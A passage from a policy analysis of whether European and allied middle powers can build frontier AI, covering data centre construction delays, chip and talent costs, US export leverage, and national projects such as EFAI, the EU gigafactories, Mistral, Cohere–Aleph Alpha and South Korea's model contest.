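Most of the other countries in the study take two to three years. These figures exclude early planning and land permits, and the authors assume another year before a site reaches full capacity. A German site approved on the project's first day would therefore switch on its first chips only six months before the end of the four years. Delays usually come from connecting to the electricity grid, which is already holding up or diverting large projects in the EU, according to interface, a European technology think tank.

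Governments can shorten these times. France has prepared sites with land permits already in place, and Leicht points out that Germany built liquefied gas terminals within ten months in 2022. Even in the United States, some sites take much less time than the average. OpenAI's first building at Abilene, Texas, had power in 13 months, partly because on-site gas turbines supplied electricity before the grid could.

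When choosing where to build a data centre, speed of construction matters more than low local costs. Chips and other computing equipment make up about 80 per cent of a data centre's capital cost and sell for similar prices everywhere, so low wages or cheap land save little. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American site about $550 million over its life, more than a doubling of its electricity price would. At the same rate, a year's delay to a 5- or 6-gigawatt site would cost a commercial owner about $28–33 billion.

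The coalition's bigger problem with delay is that the frontier keeps advancing. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In a June interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht estimated that every six months of waiting would add about $100 billion to the project's price. At that rate, the price would reach nearly $600 billion in December 2026.

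The $25 billion for interim compute is supposed to let researchers start work before the new sites open. It would pay for 20 months of a cluster like the one Anthropic rents from xAI, but construction would take longer than that in every country in the table. Some of the money would also have to be spent on converting supercomputers.

Spreading training across countries could help. Developers have usually trained their largest models at one site, but Epoch AI argues in *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* that they can divide a training run among smaller data centres built where there is spare power. Each site trains on part of the data, and the sites regularly combine their changes to the model's weights. In the RAND study *Pooling Europe's compute*, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) find that this would make power easier to obtain. It would also make it easier for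 countries to agree, because more of them could host part of the system.

It would not supply any chips. Leicht's 3 million chips are equivalent to about 7.6 million of Nvidia's older H100s, more than twice the 3.2 million that Andersson Lipcsey and Negele expect Europe to have by 2030 from confirmed and likely projects. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects far more, almost 21 gigawatts of AI computing in Europe by 2031, of which the project would take about a quarter. It assumes that companies will build most of what they have announced. In either case, much of the capacity will belong to companies that want it for their own customers.

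### Obstacles that money does not remove

The coalition would have to buy its chips from American companies. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* says it is hard to envision a national computing project outside China that is wholly independent of American technology in the near term. Washington could therefore stop the coalition's project by withholding chips, and Leicht thinks it would be tempted to, since it was willing to restrict finished models. Brookings says Washington could also attach conditions to chip licences and apply pressure through security relationships.

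Nvidia would probably lobby for the sale, because it wants more customers and less dependence on a few large American companies. Leicht considers this the coalition's best protection, along with a threat to withhold the lithography machines and memory that American companies need. But Nvidia may not have enough chips to sell. Three million chips is about half of what it will make in 2026, judging by Epoch AI's comparison with Huawei, and other buyers have already reserved much of its production.

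Hiring would also be difficult. The project would need researchers who have worked at the leading American companies, because they know unpublished methods. Leicht calls hiring them a more or less legal form of industrial espionage. This approach may not work for much longer, since the companies increasingly keep their own teams from learning each other's secrets.

The staff budget allows $2.5 billion for about seven founders, $10 billion for 150 senior researchers and $40 billion for a technical staff of 3,000. At least another $10 billion would compensate recruits for shares they lose by leaving American companies before the shares fully become theirs. The total is $62.5 billion, which Leicht rounds up to $65 billion. Some of these amounts look too high. At the $5–8 million a year that Leicht proposes, 150 senior researchers would cost $3–4.8 billion over four years, rather than the budgeted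 $10 billion. The 3,000 technical staff would average $3.3 million each per year, because the project would have to pay in cash what American companies pay partly in shares.

The founders' budget, about $360 million each, looks too low. Dario Amodei owns about 2 per cent of Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and the company was seeking a valuation near $1 trillion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. At that price, his stake would be worth nearly $20 billion. Public money cannot match such fortunes, so the project would have to attract leaders who believe in its purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI both plan to list their shares, which could help a little, because employees who can sell their shares can better afford to leave.

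The recruits would also want good coding agents, and the best ones are American. Leicht notes that Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for building competing ones. He sets aside $3 billion for access, but that money would not help if the seller refused or the US government forbade the sale. The coalition could run a Chinese open-weight model instead, although such models have trailed American ones most on long programming tasks. The problem would be most serious at the start, before the project had a strong model of its own to write code.

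The coalition might also fall apart. Leicht worries that Washington could offer one member, most plausibly Britain, large data centre investments and an exemption from export controls in return for leaving. He proposes that members irrevocably commit most of their money, staff and sites early. Members would then lose more by leaving, but governments would also be more reluctant to join. In *The Future's Not Set*, a reply to Leicht, guywj thinks the politics of the coalition are the hard part and would test the coalition on something cheaper first.

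Voters could end the project too. Data centres are unpopular in many places, and people who fear AI may object to paying for more of it. Leicht describes the $80 billion for voters and regions as effectively "a package of bribes", though he thinks many of the payments are defensible policies in themselves. The payments might win over a town worried about electricity prices, but they would do less to persuade people who expect AI to take their jobs.

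Even if all this worked, the developer would need customers. Leicht expects a single frontier model to help for only about three months before the leaders surpass it. American companies can use their revenue to pay for the next model, but the coalition's developer would start with mainly governments and security-sensitive businesses as customers. Martens argues in *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier?* that the EU lacks the large business markets, giant cloud companies and private investment needed to recover the fixed cost of training.

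Price competition makes this harder, because customers who do not need the best model can choose a much cheaper one, which limits what anyone can charge for the best. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* gives prices of $1.15 per million fragments of text produced by MiniMax M2.5, a popular Chinese open-weight model, and $25 for the same amount from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Even Anthropic expected an operating profit of only about 5 per cent of revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Leicht accepts that the coalition might have to push its companies towards the new developer's models, although he counts such pressure among the dangers of backing a national developer.

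### Cheaper routes

A government unsure whether it needs a frontier model has good reason to look for something cheaper. In *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, Frederike objects to a new enthusiasm in European policy circles for frontier access "no matter the cost". Governments can make a mistake by dismissing a dangerous future or by committing to one that never arrives.

One cheaper option is to copy Chinese developers' efficient methods. A European team could start from the designs that DeepSeek and Moonshot have published instead of repeating years of experiments. It could also buy better chips than Chinese companies can, at least while Washington allowed it. These advantages are a good argument for building a capable model cheaply.

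Efficiency is a weaker argument for reaching the frontier, because American developers can use the same published methods with far more compute. Europe 2031, a fictional scenario about Europe falling behind in AI, adds that chips and efficiency "compound rather than substitute", since developers with more chips can test more ideas for saving compute. At the rate of progress used earlier to explain China's lag, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods would trail by about 11 months. The coalition would be spending perhaps $50 billion on a fast follower, which would have limited uses.

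Specialised models are a more promising use of a smaller budget. Most businesses do not need one system that can do everything, and Hugging Face argues that smaller, self-contained models suit all but the largest companies better. guywj thinks AI may split into many specialised models, which would make spending heavily on a general one a costly mistake. Brookings favours concentrating on AI for factories, hospitals, railways and power grids. Japanese, Korean and European companies hold data from these places that American developers cannot download, and many operators would refuse a Chinese system at any price. Near-frontier Chinese models also cost almost nothing to copy, which weakens the commercial case for building another general model.

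But Brookings expects even this programme to need several hundred billion dollars over several years, because it includes computing, energy, chips and adapting industries. China is a strong competitor here too, and installed 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. A specialised model also would not replace a general one, so a country with excellent factory software would still have to import the model that searches its banks' code for flaws. Specialisation can earn a country money and give others a reason to trade with it, but it does little to reduce its dependence on frontier models.

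The boldest cheap option is to bet on a new architecture, or basic design, that might need much less data or compute than today's models. Leicht mentions two laboratories making this bet. AMI, founded by the French researcher Yann LeCun, works on "world models", which learn to predict how their surroundings will change. LawZero, founded by Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, is trying to build AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.

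The best argument for these bets is that a country with few chips should avoid the contest in which chips matter most. They are also cheap. A $1 billion laboratory needs only a one-in-a-thousand chance of success to be as good a bet per dollar as a $500 billion project with an even chance. Present methods could also reach a limit that more compute cannot overcome, and a country that had funded nothing else would then have no alternative ready.

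Leicht replies that a developer with plenty of compute and talent would probably find the new method first. It can try many more ideas and test the promising ones at a scale large enough to show their strengths and weaknesses. If a small laboratory did find the method first, a large developer could copy it and train a much bigger model. OpenAI's secrecy protected its lead in reasoning models for only a few months, and a laboratory that publishes its work would have less protection.

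History only partly supports this reply. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, but OpenAI, then much smaller, did more to turn it into a leading product. A rich company can therefore overlook the value of its own discovery. But OpenAI then needed billions of dollars from Microsoft to exploit the transformer, and today's large developers watch each other's research closely. A new architecture would help a middle power most if it worked well with little compute and gained little from more, because a richer competitor could not then overtake the middle power simply by building a larger version. No one has yet found a general-purpose method like that.

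## Projects in Europe and Canada

No project in Europe or Canada has a budget near the $500 billion that Leicht estimates for a new frontier developer. The largest, the European Union's plan for AI data centres, would cost about 7 per cent of that, and most of its funding is not yet secured. Many of the projects provide computing power or help industry use AI. The few that develop models rely on new methods, smaller models or customers who value control over their AI.

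### The European Future AI Initiative

Seven countries and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris on 2 December 2026. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland will combine public computing capacity with private investment to create a research laboratory, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) describes it as an open, non-profit laboratory that will study new AI architectures, such as models of the physical world. The laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027 with more than €1 billion in initial funding, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

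Most of the money appears to be private. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports that companies and other private partners have pledged €800 million over five years, while governments contribute time on public computers. The pledges average €160 million a year, which would cover at most 37 senior researchers at the $5–8 million a year that Leicht would pay them, with nothing left for other expenses. EFAI will therefore need researchers who accept much less, perhaps because they want to publish their work.

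The laboratory will reportedly get 100 million GPU-hours of computing a year. A GPU is the main type of AI chip, and a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. Since a year has 8,760 hours, the allocation equals:

100,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 11,400 chips running all year

That is 0.4 per cent of the 3 million chips in Leicht's estimate, and 2.6 per cent of those at Colossus 2. The true share may be smaller, because Leicht counts Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips and many European supercomputers use older ones. If all of EFAI's hours were on H100s, its share would be 0.15 per cent.

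This is still a lot of computing power for research. DeepSeek used 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run of V3, and EFAI could do about 35 such runs a year. It could compare many new designs and train the best ones at a substantial scale. But if a design worked, EFAI would need far more chips to turn it into a frontier model, and richer developers could copy the design and build one first.

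EFAI also overlaps with other European research projects. In November the European Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence, a "virtual institute" linking research centres in 17 countries, won a Commission competition to run a pilot, according to Nauka w Polsce's *Instytut IDEAS współtworzy superlaboratorium AI z najlepszymi ośrodkami w Europie* (2026). Its members include Poland's IDEAS institute, whose head, Piotr Sankowski, sits on EFAI's advisory committee, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). Sharing advisers may help the two projects coordinate, but the projects will probably compete for some of the same researchers.

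### The gigafactories

The EU's largest AI project would build data centres rather than models. On 30 July 2026 the Commission invited bids for up to seven "AI gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips (Stan, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, 2026). Each would be about four times as powerful as the largest data centre now running in the EU, and together they would more than double the bloc's AI compute. The Commission wants them running by mid-2028 (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies*, 2026).

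Public money would cover up to €10 billion. The EU would pay €5 billion of it, according to Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories*, and member states would pay the rest. Loupia (2026) reported in *IA : Bruxelles débloque 5 milliards d’euros pour rattraper Washington et Pékin* that eighteen member states support the call. France plans to contribute €100 million. If all eighteen gave that much, they would raise only €1.8 billion, so others would have to give much more. The Commission expects at least another €20 billion from private investors. Firm commitments came to only about €1 billion when the call opened, according to Stan.

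Even the full €30 billion looks too small for seven sites. It is about $34.5 billion, or $49,000 for each of 700,000 chips, whereas Colossus 2 cost about $81,000 per chip. At that price, the budget would buy about 426,000 chips, slightly fewer than Colossus 2 has, and filling all seven sites would cost about €49 billion. The sponsors will need more private money, cheaper chips or fewer sites.

The timetable is also a problem. The European Commission announced a €20 billion plan for gigafactories in February 2025, 17 months before it invited bids. It used some of that time to expand the plan from five sites to seven after strong interest from governments and industry, according to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* (2026). But the record for computing capacity at a single site doubles about every seven months, so it grew roughly fivefold in those 17 months.

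Construction could take longer than the preparations. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate 42 months for a German site. At that pace, a gigafactory approved in January 2027 would switch on its first chips in July 2030, two years late. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, recommends special zones with faster permits, which could attract private data centres without much public spending.

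Supporters present the gigafactories as places to train frontier models without depending on the United States. Each gigafactory would have less than a quarter as many chips as Colossus 2 has today. If the capacity of the largest site keeps doubling every seven months, it will be about six times that of Colossus 2 in mid-2028. A gigafactory would then have about one twenty-sixth of the largest site's capacity, or one thirteenth if its chips were twice as fast as those at Colossus 2.

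Many users would also share the machines. ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026) lists start-ups, small businesses, industry, universities and public authorities as potential users. They could train models, adapt existing ones or run them. Sharing suits a public service, but a frontier developer would need most of a site for months, leaving little for the others.

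Stan's main criticism is that the chips will still come from America. Washington could therefore delay the gigafactories as easily as it could delay a European frontier developer. The Commission answers that steady demand from the gigafactories will encourage European companies to design AI processors and, "in due course", manufacture them. That could reduce Europe's dependence in the 2030s, but it will not provide chips for sites meant to open in 2028.

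### The 15 per cent target

Europe has about 5 per cent of the world's AI data centre capacity. In *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that a group of economists, computer scientists and former officials proposed in September 2026 raising this to 15 per cent by 2030. The group includes the Nobel prize-winning economist Philippe Aghion and Margrethe Vestager, who ran the EU's competition policy for a decade.

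The target is much harder than tripling Europe's capacity. Even if nobody else built anything, Europe would need about 3.4 times its present capacity, because its own new computers would also enlarge the world total. If the world total doubled every year for four years, Europe would need 48 times. The gigafactories would only somewhat more than double Europe's present capacity.

With 15 per cent of the world's compute, Europe would match the share China has today, and China stays within months of the frontier. But Chinese developers use much of China's compute to build their own models, whereas American cloud companies own many of Europe's data centres, and European customers use them largely to run American software. Europe could therefore reach 15 per cent without having a developer as strong as DeepSeek.

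*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (Schnitzer, Privitera, Aghion et al., 2026) calls guaranteed access to frontier AI crucial but does not propose building a European frontier model. It discusses both foreign and domestic models as ways to get access, and concentrates on foreign ones because a successful European frontier project would be extremely expensive. It warns that without far-reaching action beginning in 2026, the prosperity, sovereignty and security of all Europeans are at risk. Schnitzer and colleagues took no money or editorial direction from companies, governments or EU institutions, and they note that not every contributor endorses the whole strategy.

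In late November, *Commissione UE punta al 15% di capacità di calcolo al 2030* (Cuomo, 2026) described the target as a Commission plan. The same day, Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, presented a blueprint calling for simpler rules, faster certification and more investment. Snabe thinks Europe has 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). Even if the gigafactories open on time, they will open just after that period ends.

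Few of the critics think Europe lacks plans. Vestager complains that European governments do not take AI seriously. The Tony Blair Institute blames particular ministers, including finance ministers who guard national control of capital markets and energy ministers who defend separate electricity grids. FW.MEDIA's *IA : l’Europe n’a plus un problème de diagnostic* (2026) argues that Europe's problem now lies in carrying out its plans. Jean-Noël Barrot, a French minister, had just assured a business conference that Europe had moved on from its emphasis on regulation. The gigafactories' slow start supports the critics, though EFAI may be a better test because its sponsors have promised that it will start within months.

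In November the founders of the parcel company InPost and the voice AI company ElevenLabs joined Sankowski in asking the EU to invest more, according to Interia Biznes' *Liderzy nauki, biznesu i technologii biją na alarm ws. AI*. Experts who advised the European Commission's AI Office recommended ambitious targets for 2030 and cooperation with trusted partners that face similar constraints. Canada is one such partner, and its researchers and start-ups have gained access to EU-funded supercomputers, including Jupiter in Germany. Loupia (2026) points out in *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs* that the EU and Canada together still do not match the huge data centres in the United States.

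### AI for industry

Snabe's blueprint is mainly about using AI. It calls for Europe to lead in transforming the industries where AI has the most potential, according to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026).

Nineteen EU countries have a joint AI project called IPCEI-AI. IPCEI stands for "important project of common European interest", a category that lets governments subsidise companies more generously than EU rules usually allow. *Europe's billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026) reported that the countries want more than €10 billion to go into European industrial technologies. That is at least ten times EFAI's initial funding, and none of it depends on having the world's best model.

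The eight companies that promised in December to "win the AI race" also concentrate on industry. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* reported that President Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced the companies' joint projects, and that Macron argued Europeans had no choice but to go faster. Euronews reported that the projects could generate up to €150 billion a year, which is a forecast of what they might earn or save, not money that governments and investors have promised.

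### Mistral

Mistral is the European company closest to being a frontier developer. Former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded it in Paris in 2023. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, mostly from ASML, at a valuation of €11.7 billion.

Mistral's largest models are not unusually expensive. In December 2025 it published the weights of Mistral Large 3, which it trained on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. The model has 675 billion weights and uses 41 billion of them for each fragment of text, almost the same proportions as DeepSeek's V3 from a year earlier. The company also makes much smaller models that customers can run on their own equipment.

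Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the Financial Times in February 2026 that the company's annualized revenue had grown from $20 million to more than $400 million in a year, and that he expected it to pass a billion by the end of 2026. $400 million would pay for only about ten days of the computing that Anthropic rents from xAI.

In March 2026 Mistral borrowed $830 million to equip a data centre near Paris with 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips. It is also investing €1.2 billion in a site in Sweden, which it plans to open in 2027. It wants 200 megawatts of capacity in Europe by the end of 2027, about a fifth of what the New Carlisle site in Indiana already provides for Anthropic.

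Mistral earns much of its money by adapting models for companies and governments that want to keep control of their data. This is a sensible business for a company that cannot outspend its rivals. Mistral also gives Europe a team that knows how to train large models, which would be useful if Europe lost access to foreign ones, even if the team's models were some way behind the best.

### Cohere and Aleph Alpha

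In April 2026 the Canadian developer Cohere agreed to combine with Aleph Alpha, a German company once seen as a possible rival to OpenAI. The Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl and had backed Aleph Alpha, promised about $600 million. Journalists reported a valuation of around $20 billion for the combined company.

Neither partner was trying to build the most capable model. Aleph Alpha stopped competing on large models in 2024 and turned to helping companies and public authorities use AI. Cohere sells models to businesses that want to run them privately. It designed its 2025 model, Command A, to run on two chips, which a customer such as a bank can afford and which nobody can switch off from abroad.

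The deal gives Cohere German government and industrial customers, and gives Aleph Alpha the backing of a better-funded developer. Germany's best-known language model company now depends on a Canadian one. That may be a good trade for the German government, since Canada is a close ally with similar worries about American suppliers. But the partners still need American chips, and Cohere's government-supported data centre in Ontario relies on CoreWeave, an American cloud company. The combined company would therefore protect its customers better against losing access to American models than against losing access to American hardware.

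### Canada, Britain and Switzerland

Besides public supercomputers, Canada's C$2 billion compute strategy provides up to C$700 million to attract private data centres and up to C$300 million to help smaller companies pay for computing. The government promised Cohere C$240 million from the strategy in December 2024, before the Aleph Alpha deal. It set aside another C$926 million over five years for public AI infrastructure in its 2025 budget. These sums would support many researchers and companies, but Leicht's figure for hardware costs alone is more than a hundred times the combined funding of the two programmes.

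Britain has built public computers and invested in companies, but it has no national frontier model. Its largest public AI computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, cost £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips, about half of EFAI's yearly allocation. The government plans to expand public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. Its Sovereign AI unit also took part in a $1.1 billion funding round for Ineffable Intelligence, which the former DeepMind researcher David Silver founded to build AI that learns from its own experience instead of human data. This method could lead to frontier models if it works, so the investment resembles EFAI's bet on new architectures, though Britain would own only a small share of the company.

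Switzerland has made a complete model for very little money. In September 2025 the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich released Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They trained it on 15 trillion fragments of text in more than 1,000 languages, using the public supercomputer Alps. The larger version took about 6 million chip-hours, or 6 per cent of the chip-hours EFAI will reportedly have each year.

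The Swiss team published Apertus's weights, its training code and the methods for rebuilding its training data. Another country could use these to study how Apertus works or train its own version, which it could not do with most open-weight models. The team also left out websites whose owners had asked AI developers not to use them. Apertus is less capable than the leading models because it had much less compute and could use less data. The model is better suited to a canton that needs a transparent model in Romansh than to a bank that wants to search its code for security flaws.

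### Which projects aim at the frontier

The table compares the computing power available to these projects with the 3 million chips in Leicht's estimate. The chips are from different generations, so the shares are approximate.

| Project | AI chips | Share of 3 million | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven EU gigafactories, planned | 700,000 | 23% | Computing for many users, including developers of large models |
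| One gigafactory | 100,000 | 3% | The same |
| Mistral's site near Paris | 13,800 | 0.5% | Training and running Mistral's models |
| EFAI | 11,400 (equivalent) | 0.4% | Research on new architectures |
| Alps, Switzerland | 10,752 | 0.4% | Science, including Apertus |
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,448 | 0.2% | Research |

The gigafactories are the only public project large enough to support a serious attempt to train a frontier model with current methods. Such an attempt would require governments to give one developer most of the chips at several sites and to link those sites for training. Governments have not chosen a developer for this, and the call instead promises access to many kinds of users.

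EFAI and Ineffable Intelligence aim to reach the frontier by a different route, but they could get there only if a new method made today's shortage of chips matter much less. Mistral wants to stay competitive with leading models, while Cohere, IPCEI-AI and Apertus serve customers who have other priorities. Most of these projects could succeed without reaching the frontier.

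## Projects in Asia and the Gulf

South Korea has come closer to the frontier than any other country outside the United States and China, though its best model scored about a quarter below the leading American ones in August 2026. Elsewhere in Asia, governments mostly want models that handle their own languages and industries. The Gulf states have put most of their effort into data centres.

### What governments are building

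CNAS, a think tank in Washington, has the widest count of government projects. Its *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) had found 184 "sovereign AI" projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, up from one in January 2023. To be included, a project must have a documented government commitment, a material contribution such as money or computing time, and an explicit national purpose. If the budget is public, the government's share must be at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for a model or dataset.

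The CNAS count excludes the United States and China, as well as contracts to buy ready-made AI. It includes projects that governments have only announced, some of which may never happen, and counts a small language model the same as a data centre worth billions. The total is therefore better evidence of how many governments want their own AI than of how much they have built.

Most of the projects provide computing power, including 80 per cent of those added in the first half of 2026. About 63 make or adapt models. CNAS reports that about 40 per cent of these trained their models from scratch, but its count of 21 is only a third of 63. Another 25 disclose which existing model they started from, and 14 of these used Meta's Llama. The origin of the remaining 17 or so is unknown, so reliance on foreign models could be wider than the known cases suggest.

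About two-thirds of the models trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion weights, compared with 2.8 trillion in Moonshot's Kimi K3. CNAS finds that all of them lag far behind the frontier. They can still do useful work. For example, the Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model did this better than one of Meta's Llama models.

### National models built on foreign ones

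Adapting an existing model is much cheaper than training one from scratch. A team downloads the weights, continues training on text in its own language, and adds examples of the answers it wants. National projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates have done this with Alibaba's Qwen. Uganda's Sunflower model, for example, covers 31 Ugandan languages, most of which have too small a market to attract a foreign developer.

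Nobody abroad can switch off the finished model, but the team still depends on the original developer to keep publishing new versions, and it has to repeat much of its adaptation for each one. Its model may also keep the original's gaps and political slant on subjects the local training did not cover. Chatham House considers relying on foreign open models significantly better than relying on proprietary ones, but still a form of dependence.

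Kazakhstan's national model, AlemLLM, depends more on its supplier than Singapore's does. The Chinese company 01.AI gave direct technical support and reportedly provided a proprietary base model. If the base is private, Kazakhstan cannot use the work of other developers who adapt the same model, as Singapore can with Qwen. 01.AI also decided in early 2025 to stop training very large models, so Kazakhstan may need a different supplier for the next version.

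Projects that build on another developer's model can later switch to a different one. Singapore built versions of its SEA-LION model on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma before it released one built on Qwen in November 2025. A university in Abu Dhabi based its K2 Think model of September 2025 on Qwen, then replaced Qwen a few months later with its own 70-billion-parameter model. A country with a capable team can start with a borrowed model before training its own.

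### South Korea's contest

In June 2025, South Korea's government announced a contest to develop national AI models, with a target of 95 per cent of the leading models' performance. Fifteen groups applied and the government chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage. It planned to compare their models about every six months, drop the weakest and give the others more support.

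The chip research firm SemiAnalysis puts the South Korean government's total budget for the contest at about $350 million (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*). For the first round, the government rented the equivalent of 3,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips from SK Telecom and Naver for the other three groups to use. It also spent about $45 million on data such as books and television broadcasts.

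SK Telecom supplied its own chips. The company trained its first entry, A.X K1, on 1,024 to 1,536 H200s for about 73 days, according to CNAS. That is 1.8 to 2.7 million chip-hours, slightly less than DeepSeek reported for V3 a year earlier.

In January 2026 the government eliminated NC AI, which finished last, and disqualified Naver for using Alibaba components to process images and sound. Contestants could copy a foreign design but had to train every component themselves. Kan and colleagues write that the government settled this rule only after the groups had submitted their models, which makes the disqualification look harsh. Motif Technologies, a start-up founded in February 2025, took the empty place.

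The government announced the second-round results in August and later published the full scores, which 최, 안 and 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*, reported:

| Team and model | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom, A.X K2 | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage, Solar Open2 | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research, K-EXAONE 2.0 | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
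| Motif, Motif 3 | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif was eliminated despite having the best benchmark results. Motif 3 scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's general index, the highest of any model from outside the United States and China, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026). Edaily reported that SK Telecom's model scored 35 and LG's 31. The three leading American models scored between 61 and 63 at the time, and the government calculated that a Korean model needed more than 57 to meet the 95 per cent target (*Second round of the extended match*, Money Today, 2026). Motif 3 reached about 75 per cent of the top score and LG's model about half.

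Ryu Je-myung, the vice-minister in charge, said Motif's model had scored lower on usability. Kan and colleagues think some of the criteria favoured large companies, which already have customers and partners. The government had set a target for performance but then gave measured performance only 40 of the 100 points. Judging usefulness does make sense if the aim is to get Korean companies to use Korean AI.

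Motif's result is also the best evidence in Asia that a small team can get fairly close to the frontier cheaply. Kan and colleagues estimate that the compute for training Motif 3 cost about $15 million. Each surviving team gets about 1,000 newer B200 chips for the third round, which cost about 40 billion won ($30 million) to rent, but Motif gets none of this support.

### A second Korean project

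By September the government doubted that its contest could keep up. In October it announced a separate frontier project with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public money, ten times the contest's budget (Nam 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). About 3.9 trillion won would provide 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips, and the rest would buy training data. The government would take shares in the developer instead of giving grants, and private investors would also have to contribute. With 11 trillion won of private money, the total would reach 16 trillion won, or about $12 billion (서 2026, *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*).

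The chip budget comes to about $290,000 per chip, more than three times the per-chip cost of Colossus 2, which includes the building. Newer chips cost more, but probably not that much more, so the budget most likely includes several years of running costs.

South Korea is aiming lower than the word "frontier" suggests. Ryu called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with American companies and set the goal of a model nearly as good as China's best open ones (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*). This would make South Korea a fast follower, and the usual objection is that its companies could download the Chinese model for free. Ryu's answer is that the country needs a competitive model as a security and strategic asset. That is a fair reason for a ministry or an army to want one, but it gives companies such as shipbuilders little reason to pay for it.

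The contest continues alongside the new project. The government expects to choose two finalists in February 2027 and start the frontier project in March (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon argues that industry also needs cheaper, specialised models, but Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University says companies and public bodies will probably prefer the frontier model once it exists. Opposition politician Han Dong-hoon rejects the government's explanation that the AI landscape has changed, arguing that American and Chinese models were already advancing when the contest began. He wrote that "what was lacking was our strategy" (quoted in Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*).

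South Korea's National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December. The budget includes 9.4 trillion won for AI, according to 김 (2026) in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요*. The total does not show whether the frontier project kept its full 4.7 trillion won. Industry representatives and academics want the government to buy Korean models as well as pay for their development.

Private plans for data centres are far larger. In July South Korea announced $919 billion of investment to build 18.4 gigawatts of capacity by 2035. Kan and colleagues expect much of it to go to customers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The country could later reassign some of it to its own developers, provided Nvidia keeps supplying the chips.

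### Japan

Japan has announced more public money than South Korea but has achieved less in general models. In December 2025 the Japanese press reported that the government would provide about 1 trillion yen ($6.4 billion) over five years for a new company drawing on engineers from SoftBank and Preferred Networks. The company would train a model with about a trillion weights, which Japanese manufacturers, including the country's strong robot makers, could then adapt for factories and robots.

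SoftBank, a telecommunications company, had more than 10,000 Nvidia chips for AI by mid-2025, and its subsidiary SB Intuitions has trained a Japanese model called Sarashina with 460 billion weights. SoftBank also moved its model for the telecom industry onto Sarashina so that it can process the data entirely within Japan (SoftBank, 2025). But its parent company, SoftBank Group, which is Japan's largest AI investor, evidently expects the best models to come from America. It invested about $30 billion in OpenAI in 2025, nearly five times what the government planned to spend on the national model over five years.

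Preferred Networks, a Tokyo company that also designs its own AI chips, has trained the PLaMo models from scratch, sometimes on computers the government paid for. It concentrates on Japanese and on models small enough for customers to run themselves. Japan's Digital Agency chose the company's translation model for civil servants to use.

Sakana AI, co-founded by Llion Jones, who helped invent the transformer at Google, avoids competing for chips. It became known for "model merging", in which a program combines the weights of existing open models in many ways, tests the results and keeps the best. This can produce a good Japanese mathematics model from one model that is good at Japanese and another that is good at mathematics. Merging takes very little compute, but it depends on other companies continuing to publish models worth merging.

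### India

India has 11 projects in the CNAS index, more than any other country. The IndiaAI Mission assigned 44 per cent of its $1.25 billion to computing. By late 2025 the mission offered researchers and start-ups more than 38,000 chips at a subsidised price of less than a dollar an hour. The pool is large, but many users share it.

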